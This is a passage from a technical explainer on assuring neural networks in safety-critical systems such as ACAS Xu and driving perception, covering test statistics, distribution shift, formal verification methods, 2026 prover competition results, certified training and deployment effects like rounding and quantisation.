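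An error rate that sounds low can still mean frequent errors. ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a wrong advisory about every 17 minutes. A rate of one in a million would produce one about every 12 days of continuous use.

The tests also have to be independent. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so 3,000 frames from a two-minute video of one landing provide little more evidence than a single test. Gariel and colleagues want the certification data to come at least from separate flights, and preferably from an independent party.

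Reusing the same tests also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each with a true failure probability of one in a thousand, and tests them all on the same 3,000 examples. Each network has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developer could then present that network as proven.

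### When the tests differ from real use

Even with independent tests, the formula holds only if the test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by researchers from German carmakers, suppliers and institutes, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) warn that this assumption often fails in practice. The weather changes, a new car model has its camera in a different position, or some kinds of object become more common. Engineers call such changes distribution shift.

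Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on one image in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If 1% of the test images were taken at night, the overall failure rate in testing is about one in 5,000, and the detector has a better than even chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a set of that size. The tester would conclude that it fails less than once in a thousand images. But if 30% of driving is at night, the real rate is about one in 330. More tests with the same mix would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

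Gariel and colleagues propose separate maximum error rates for particular weather, lighting and distances, so that good results in easy conditions can't offset bad ones when another aircraft is close. Each limit needs its own tests. Testing a limit of one failure in a thousand at night takes about 3,000 night-time images, however many daytime images the network has handled correctly.

### Covering the operating domain

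To choose these situations, the developer needs a list of the conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a camera that detects other aircraft, Gariel and colleagues include location, weather, time of day, traffic, and the characteristics of the other aircraft and the camera. They ask the developer to list all such conditions and the proportions in which they will occur. An assessor can then sort the test images by condition and look for gaps.

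Each condition is easy to check separately, but failures may depend on combinations, such as low sun on a wet runway. Ten conditions with five possible values each have 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. A common compromise is to count pairs. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Coverage is the share of these combinations that appear in the dataset. Since every image contains 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all.

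One image for each combination gives little evidence about failure rates, however. To support a failure-rate limit of one in a thousand for every pair, the tester would need at least 3,000 × 25 = 75,000 images, spread perfectly evenly across the pairs, and the network would have to pass on all of them. Doing the same for every full combination would take about 29 billion images.

An even spread also conflicts with the requirement to match real use, in which some combinations are very rare. The tester can resolve this by measuring the failure rate in each situation and weighting it by how often that situation is likely to occur. This requires good estimates of those frequencies.

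A list of conditions can also leave something out. Input distribution coverage, one of the measures in ADEPT, replaces the list with a second network that learns to compress each input into a few numbers. A program then counts the combinations of these numbers that the tests include. Kim and colleagues say that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the second network learns from existing data. If none of those images show snow, the network may be unable to represent it, and a dataset without snow could still get a high score.

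### Bounds from the training data

Since test data is expensive, it would help if the training results gave a guarantee of their own. Generalisation bounds are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. One of the simplest applies when training chooses among H possible networks using N examples drawn at random. With confidence 1 − α,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/α)) / 2N).

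H appears in the formula because the more candidates there are, the greater the chance that one looks good by luck. Trying 20 networks on one test set is misleading for the same reason.

If each of the 13,300 weights and biases in an ACAS Xu network is stored in 32 bits, there are 2⁴²⁵⁶⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln H is about 295,000. Even if the network's 2.7 million points from the score table had been a random sample, the bound would only guarantee that the true error rate is at most 23 percentage points above the training error. For an image network with 25 million weights and a million training images, the last term of the formula is more than 1,600%, so the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

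Researchers have found sharper bounds, for example by measuring how far they can compress a trained network. These bounds can fall below 100% for some image networks, but they are still far above the measured error rates. Held-out tests give much tighter bounds because the network is fixed before testing starts, which makes H equal to 1. With 3,000 tests, the same formula allows a gap of only about 2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Both kinds of guarantee hold only if future inputs resemble the sample.

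### Adversarial examples

A network can pass millions of random tests and still fail on an input almost identical to one it has passed. For example, a neuron might add up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. But if an attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others by the same amount, all the changes add up, and the sum moves by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Random noise has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing exactly this pattern.

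In a real network, the attacker finds the pattern by running the training method in reverse, adjusting the input to increase the loss. One of the two methods that Harel-Canada and colleagues used looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, f the network and y the correct answer for x. Average accuracy hardly reflects such failures, because it counts each input according to how often it occurs, and these patterns almost never occur by chance.

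How much this matters for safety is debatable. Attackers have fooled networks by altering real stop signs, but Gariel and colleagues consider it impossible for anyone to manipulate large parts of what an aircraft's camera sees in open airspace. If nobody is attacking the system, the 3/p formula still holds despite adversarial examples, because it applies only to inputs that arise in ordinary use.

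Adversarial examples undermine the practice of treating one test as evidence about similar cases. If the braking controller computes slip correctly for a wheel speed of 10 metres per second, an engineer can expect the right answer at 10.1, because the same formula applies and the engineer can read it. A correct answer from a network gives no such assurance about nearby inputs. The region around even one small image contains far too many inputs to test individually, so engineers who need assurance about all of them have to use mathematical proof.

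## What can be proved about a single network, and how?

A prover checks whether a condition on a network's outputs holds for every input in a set, including untested ones. It may find a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time without an answer. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) classifies provers by whether they are complete. A sound prover never declares a false property proved, and any prover used for safety has to be sound. A complete prover also always reaches an answer if given enough time. Incomplete provers sometimes return "unknown", but they can handle larger networks.

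A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the main methods work. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

z = x₁ − x₂, a = ReLU(z), b = ReLU(z − 0.5), y = a − 2b.

The claim is that y never exceeds 0.6. A reader can check this by hand, because z lies between −1 and 1 and there are only three cases. If z is negative, both neurons are off (their output is zero) and y = 0. If z is between 0 and 0.5, only a is on, and y = z. If z is above 0.5, both are on, and y = z − 2(z − 0.5) = 1 − z. The highest value of y is therefore 0.5, so the claim is true. An ACAS Xu network has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, so a prover needs a way to skip almost all of them.

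### Exact solving

When each neuron is fixed as either on or off, the network is a linear function, and ordinary linear programming can find its maximum. Exact methods use this and are designed to examine as few combinations of on and off neurons as possible.

Reluplex, the 2017 prover by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU that connects them. To refute the claim about y, it might start from z = 0, a = 0.7 and b = 0, which gives y = 0.7. These values satisfy all the linear equations, but a ReLU with an input of 0 can't have an output of 0.7. Reluplex can repair this by raising z to 0.7. Now b should be 0.2, and correcting it lowers y to 0.3, which is no longer a counterexample. Sometimes such repairs lead to a real counterexample, and sometimes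 they repeat without reaching one. After several failed repairs of the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off. This saves time because many neurons never need to be split. Even so, Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

Mixed-integer programming uses general-purpose solvers for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The prover gives each neuron a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. For a, whose input lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

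a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ δ, a ≤ z + 1 − δ.

The constraints allow only a = z when δ = 1 and only a = 0 when δ = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver first lets each switch δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but allows outputs the neuron can't produce. At z = 0, for example, δ = 0.5 would allow a = 0.5, although the neuron outputs 0. The solver then restricts the switches to 0 or 1, one after another, until it has the exact maximum, which here is 0.5.

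The constraints include the limits on the neuron's input, and the method works better when these limits are tight. If z were known only to lie between −10 and 10, a fractional switch would allow a = 5 at z = 0, and the solver would have to force many more switches to whole numbers. Tight limits on every neuron therefore help even an exact solver, and sometimes they are enough to prove a property by themselves.

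### Bound propagation

The simplest way to get such limits is to pass intervals through the network. In the example, z lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The input to b lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit on y is then 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This limit is correct but too high to prove the claim, because no input produces both the largest a and the smallest b. The largest a occurs only at z = 1, while the smallest b requires z to be at most 0.5. This method ignores such dependencies between values at every layer, so the limits usually get looser as the network gets deeper.

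CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps some of the connections by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a neuron's input h can be anything from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the two lines that enclose its output:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Neurons that are always on or always off within the input set are called stable and need no approximation. Both neurons in the example are unstable. Since y = a − 2b, an upper limit on y needs an upper line for a and a lower line for b. The upper line gives a ≤ (z + 1)/2. For b, slopes of 0 and 1 give b ≥ 0 and b ≥ z − 0.5. A linear program that uses both lower lines finds the largest upper bound on y at z = 0.5, where y ≤ 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. That is better than 1 but still not below 0.6.

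CROWN avoids the linear program by using only one lower line for each neuron. It works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with the appropriate line until only the inputs are left. In the example this gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)z.

With α = 0, the limit is 1, no better than the one from the intervals. With α = 1, it is 3. With α = 0.25, z cancels out and the limit is 0.75, the same as the linear program found. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, similar to the way a network is trained. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor search makes the result less precise but not wrong. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

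However, no choice of slope can get below 0.75. At z = 0.5, the real value of a is 0.5, but its upper line allows 0.75, and no lower line for b can offset the difference.

### Branch and bound

The remaining error disappears if the prover splits the problem at z = 0. For z ≤ 0, both neurons are off and y = 0. For z ≥ 0, a is exactly z, so y ≤ z − 2 × max(0, z − 0.5), which is at most 0.5. Both limits are below 0.6, which proves the claim. The prover examined two cases instead of three because it never had to split b. In a large network, one good bound can save the prover from checking billions of combinations.

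In the general method, branch and bound, the prover computes a bound for the current case. If the bound is good enough, the prover drops the case. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the case in two and repeats the process on each half. For ReLU networks this method is complete, apart from rounding errors, because after enough splits every neuron is stable and the bounds are exact.

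The prover can also split the inputs. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and halving their ranges a few times makes most neurons stable. A network that takes small colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so for images it is usually better to split neurons. PyRAT, a prover from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ones. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines optimised slopes with an efficient way of including the split conditions in the bounds. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of neuron states it has ruled out, so that it doesn't examine them again.

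An engineer may want more than a yes or no. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.4, a prover could have refuted it with a single point, such as z = 0.5, without showing how much of the input set is affected. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe backward analysis, which starts from the unwanted outputs and works out which inputs lead to them. Here, those are the inputs with z between 0.4 and 0.6, exactly 10% of the square of possible inputs. For robustness, the corresponding measure is the maximal safe radius, the largest distance from a given input within which the decision can't change. A successful proof gives a lower bound on this radius, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound. Finding the exact value is intractable in general.

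### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that could always find one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

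VNN-COMP 2026, the prover competition, includes a benchmark of 3-SAT problems turned into networks, and the construction shows why verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. For the clause "p or q or not r", the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs add up to zero only when every clause is true. A prover works with continuous ranges, so the network also has to rule out values such as 0.5. For each variable x, two more neurons compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and these values are added into a second total. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A prover that could quickly decide, for any network, whether such an input exists could therefore also decide 3-SAT quickly.

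Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed for the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since each variable becomes one input of the network, the hypothesis implied that every complete prover must sometimes take exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported in their blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, found by an internal Claude model and checked by computer. Arguments that assumed the hypothesis therefore no longer support the claim that exponential time is unavoidable. The NP-completeness result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

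This makes no difference to the speed of provers. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is only slightly below exponential. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, and the networks that engineers want to verify may be much easier. Difficulty depends heavily on how many neurons are unstable, which can vary even between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a neuron's input h always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs h. An engineer could replace it with ReLU(h − 2) − ReLU(2 − h) + 2, which also equals h but contains two unstable neurons. The program Relusplitter rewrites networks in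 a similar way to make properties harder to prove. PyRAT answered every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition, but only 94 of the 120 queries in a benchmark built with Relusplitter.

### What provers achieved in 2026

The competition provides the best public evidence of what provers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven provers on 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 provers and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. The organisers ran all the provers on rented computers of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a GPU. The time limits for a benchmark usually added up to no more than six hours, which left 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance.

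A prover earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and got nothing if it ran out of time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best prover on each benchmark scored 100. This gave a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

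| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
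| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The two sets of aviation networks are no longer difficult for the best provers. Three provers answered all 186 ACAS Xu instances, and seven answered all 62 for the Collins networks. PyRAT took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu checks. A solved instance is not necessarily one that the network passes. The public ACAS Xu networks fail a quarter of the checks, and the Collins networks fail more than a quarter. The extended track, which had six further benchmarks, included 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, and four provers found a counterexample to every one.

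A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple suggests that the difficulty lies more in proving properties than in finding counterexamples. It searches for counterexamples with a standard adversarial attack, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed every instance that plain linear bounds could prove. But on ACAS Xu, where nobody had done this, SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

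Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It answered 3,108 regular instances and scored 2,278.6 points, against the winner's 2,344.0. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6, and NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, was fourth. Vibecheck mostly combines published techniques, including linear bounds with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Writing a fast prover evidently no longer takes a specialist team several years. None of Vibecheck's answers in the regular track counted as wrong, although a competition measures speed better than it establishes soundness.

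### What the score leaves out

The figure of 94% depends on the choice of instances. Almost a third of them come from the sentence-classifier benchmark, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share drops to 91%. A prover can also score 100 on a benchmark without solving every instance. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the traffic-sign benchmark because it found more counterexamples than any other prover, though it didn't prove a single network robust.

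The participants also have a lot of influence over the test. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the winning team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark. An engineer with a new network wouldn't have experts adjusting the prover to it, and might get worse results. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future competitions.

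The size of a network does not indicate how much has been proved about it. The largest network, VGG16, is an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all its properties, but there were only 18, each about changes to one particular image. Some of the changes affected a single pixel and others all 150,528 input values. These proofs show that the prover can process a network of this size, but they provide almost no information about how the network treats other images.

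The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN failed to answer 77 of the 200 instances, more than on any other benchmark. Transformers are the architecture behind language models and many recent image systems. They multiply input-dependent quantities together and use other functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The competition versions have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. These versions classify about 60% of the test images correctly, and each colour value could change by at most one step out of 255. One other prover, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. But the designers had removed nearly all the instances with counterexamples, so the benchmark can't be used to check whether those proofs were false.

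Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, addressed this by dividing a network into consecutive pieces. Their program finds a region that contains all possible outputs of one piece and uses it as the input set for the next. If the region is too large for the proof to succeed, the program refines it. On 7 networks with 140 properties, the program verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing provers.

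Most of the properties are local. For images, they usually cover small changes to a chosen picture. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, but the movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The main exceptions are properties of networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, direction and speed, and a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems covers every state within fixed limits. The networks in that benchmark have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

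Developers could try to cover more of the input space by proving robustness around every training example. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that training sets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items. At one second each, 100 million proofs would take more than three years on one machine, and most of the space between the examples would still be uncovered.

### Certified training

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier. In certified training, the loss depends both on the error on each example and on the limits that a prover would compute for all permitted changes to that example. If these limits allow a wrong answer, the loss rises, even if the network would give the right answer for every actual input. In the worked example, the intervals allowed y = 1 although the true maximum was 0.5. Certified training would adjust the weights to lower the interval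 limit, for instance by making more neurons stable.

Training on interval limits alone tends to produce networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on an adversarial example + w × loss on the interval limits,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. A larger w makes proofs easier and usually reduces accuracy.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200. A permitted change of 2/255 means that every colour value may shift by up to two of its 255 steps, which a person would hardly notice. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy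 is the share for which there is also a proof that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Images | Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
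| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. Good networks trained without it classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The normal network for changes of 2/255 misclassifies about one unaltered image in six, and classifies another one in six correctly but without a proof. At 8/255, it misclassifies more than two images in five. Few developers of a pedestrian detector would accept such a loss of accuracy in return for proofs about changes that a camera may rarely produce.

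Computing time is also a problem. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the time limit, using almost 35 days of computing without giving an answer. These timeouts make it unclear which of two networks is better. At 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, lower than the normal network's 66.04%. But if every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the normal one 72.62%. Kaulen selected 60 checks of these networks, of varying difficulty, for the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN answered 38 of them within the shorter time allowed there.

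Certified accuracy is also a statistic, even though it is based on proofs. The 66.04% was measured on 10,000 particular photographs. By the sampling argument used for ordinary tests, the rate for new photographs of the same kind should be within about one percentage point of that. But a driver or pilot can't tell from this rate whether the image now in front of the camera is among the 66%. The system would have to run a prover on every image as it arrived. This is feasible with interval limits, which take little longer to compute than the network's own answer, but they prove fewer images robust than a full search, which can take several minutes per image.

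## Why does a result for one network not carry over when it is joined to other parts?

Provers and test programs analyse a network as a file of weights on a development computer. The product runs a program made from that file on a different processor, and the program exchanges data with sensors, filters and often other networks. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls this program the "executable equivalent" of the trained model. It calls for separate evidence that the program still performs well enough after the conversion, and more evidence once the program is part of a larger system. It leaves open how much evidence is sufficient.

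### From the trained file to the target computer

Any step in installing a network can change its outputs. A developer exports the network from the training software, often to the ONNX format. A compiler then translates it into instructions for the target processor, and merges or reorders operations to make them faster. Many developers also quantise the network, which means storing its weights as small integers instead of fractions.

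The order of additions and subtractions can change the result because computers round after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in the common double-precision format, which cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer rounds that sum down to 2⁵³, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides the sum among parallel units that may finish in a different order each time. The same network on the same machine can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

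Most proofs treat the network as a mathematical function with exact arithmetic. If f(x) is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival, and D is the set of permitted inputs, the prover shows that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D.

Szász and colleagues write r(x, E) for the set of results that the installed program can produce in its environment E, which includes the hardware, the number format and the order of operations. A guarantee about the product requires

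z ≥ 0 for every x in D and every z in r(x, E).

There is a proof that a prover can be sound for the first statement and unsound for the second. More precise arithmetic in the prover doesn't help, because the prover would still analyse f.

Rounding differences are usually tiny. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that, for medical images, they are harmless when the leading answer is well ahead and show up only when they change which answer leads. But every ACAS Xu network has near-ties, because its scores vary continuously while the best advisory changes between situations. On the boundary between two advisories, rounding can decide which one the aircraft receives. The organisers of the 2026 prover competition had a similar problem with counterexamples close to a boundary. They settled on one version of the software for checking counterexamples,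 but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on one near a boundary may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

### Measured differences

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's output depends on the processor. They built 100,000 artificial models by joining random pieces of about 4,000 real ones, and ran them with the same random inputs on five types of accelerator. The outputs matched NVIDIA's to within a small tolerance 99.8% of the time on AMD hardware, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on a Mac. The causes of the differences included rounding, faulty implementations of single operations and different treatment of exceptional values. With compilation for speed switched on, about 2% of models on the Huawei and Mac machines failed to compile and about 1.1% gave different results from the normal mode. These results show that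 a developer can't assume two platforms will agree, but the percentages don't predict how often a real product would go wrong, because the models weren't trained for a task.

Even on one platform, settings can change a network's outputs. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reviews experiments in which the same weights produced different outputs depending on the processor instructions, the convolution algorithm, or the number of inputs the computer processed together.

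Converting a network between formats can do much more damage. In *DeltaNN* (2023), moving image classifiers between deep-learning frameworks changed up to 100% of the output labels. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that a small digit-reading network diverged by 0% in a robustness test after conversion to ONNX, but by 92.27% after conversion to Apple's CoreML format. A tester would notice failures this large within minutes, but would probably miss an error that affects one input in 100,000.

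Quantisation changes a network's weights. Suppose the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1, and the developer stores them as whole numbers from −127 to 127. The step between neighbouring values is 1/127, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 38/127, or about 0.299. But if one weight in the layer is 20, the same whole numbers must cover a range 20 times as wide. The step grows to about 0.16, and every weight between about −0.08 and 0.08 becomes zero.

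The effect of quantisation depends on the network. *Physics at the Edge* (2026) describes tests of four image networks that recognise types of neutrino interaction. After quantisation, Inception V3 lost almost no accuracy. EfficientNetV2B0 gave the same answer for every image, so its accuracy fell to 33.33%, no better than guessing among three classes. Even after quantisation-aware training, which prepares a network for the rounding in advance, EfficientNetV2B0 lost 29.54 percentage points when converted to integer arithmetic. Developers accept such risks to save energy. In these tests, the integer chip used 5 to 70 times less energy per image than the other devices.

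The installed program also has to be fast enough. In *DeltaNN*, compiler options left the labels unchanged but slowed the networks by up to 81%. ACAS Xu needs a new advisory every second, and a late advisory is based on a situation that has passed.

### What would show equivalence

An engineer can extend a proof about the exact network to the installed program by bounding how far their outputs differ. If every output of the program is within η of the exact value for all inputs in D, the lead of the best answer can shrink by at most 2η. A proof that the exact lead always exceeds 2η therefore covers the program too. With η = 0.0001, the prover has to show a lead of more than 0.0002, which is hardly more difficult than showing a lead above zero. Establishing η is difficult because the bound must hold for every order of operations that the hardware might use.

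Integers make this easier, because their sum is the same in any order unless it exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions by scaled integers, as a way to get proofs that apply to the network in use. Converting a network to this format, called quantising it, produces a different function, so the engineer must either prove its properties again or prove that its outputs stay close to the original's. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express a comparison between the two networks.

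For a network with few inputs, tests on the target computer can provide much of the evidence. An engineer can run an ACAS Xu network on the flight computer for every situation in its part of the score table and compare the advisories with those from the original network. Only the situations between the table's grid points remain unchecked. For a camera network, tests on the target can cover only a sample of the images it might receive.

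Researchers long neglected the integration of hardware and software. Zhang and Li matched 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 with the properties that IEC 61508 requires in each phase of development. For integration, they found four papers on correctness and none on completeness, repeatability or precisely defined test configurations. Research on accelerators had mostly dealt with specific hardware errors, such as bits flipped by radiation.

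Later work covers part of this gap. *DeltaNN* provides a method for varying the framework, the compiler options and the hardware, and comparing the results. Wen and colleagues measure completeness by how many of the 488 basic operations in PyTorch, a popular framework, their models used, which was 397. An assessor can't tell from this figure whether the tests of a particular network on a particular processor are complete.

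### Contracts between components

Once the network runs correctly on its processor, engineers have to connect it to other parts. For conventional components they can reason with contracts, each of which states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Suppose a distance sensor and a braking controller have these contracts:

- Sensor: if an obstacle is less than 100 metres ahead, the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true one.
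- Controller: if the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true one, the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

The sensor's guarantee is the controller's assumption, so together the contracts imply that the car stops for any obstacle that first appears 100 metres ahead. Neither proof needs details of the other component, and engineers can replace the sensor without repeating the proof about the controller. If the controller instead assumed an error of at most 1 metre, the engineers would see the mismatch before building anything.

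Suppose a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. To give the same guarantee, it would have to be accurate for every image the camera could produce, and nobody can define that set. A prover can establish robustness around particular images, but the controller's assumption concerns the distance in metres. Tests can show that the estimate is accurate for, say, 99.9% of images, but the controller's proof doesn't cover the other 0.1%. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts can't measure how safe a system is if a component breaks them.

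Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, contrast learned models with ordinary safety-critical software, for which an assessor can at least consider it possible that no faults remain. Failures in a learned model are too easy to find for that to be plausible. They propose statistical guarantees instead, but leave open, as one of their research questions, whether and how such guarantees carry over from a component to the whole system.

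A contract also has to cover the data that reaches the network. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among the software faults that corrupt sensor data before a vehicle combines it. If the camera keeps sending the same picture of an empty road, the car can drive towards a pedestrian even though the network classifies every picture correctly, so testing the network alone would not reveal the fault.

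### Errors that come in runs

A controller can tolerate some errors if another component filters them out. A tracker, for example, keeps tracking an object for a while after the detector stops reporting it. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames, and a crash becomes unavoidable only after 5 more misses, for a total of 14 in a row.

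If a detector misses a car in 10% of frames and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing it in 14 given frames in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. But whatever hid the car in one frame probably hides it in the next. Suppose that after a miss, the chance of another miss is 90%. The detector can still miss the car in 10% of frames overall, but the probability of 14 misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%. A test that reports only the share of missed frames can't distinguish between these two cases.

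*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows the same effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more.

Developers can measure these gaps, but the results depend on the conditions. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case that uses a formula to relate errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors. In one example, a car turning left misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed because it repeatedly gets that vehicle's position wrong. If rain or snow causes the errors, they are likely to occur together, so the developer needs a different formula for that weather.

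### Redundant networks

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by installing several. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examine whether this also reduces the amount of testing. If n networks fail independently and the system fails only when all of them do, then

p(system) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

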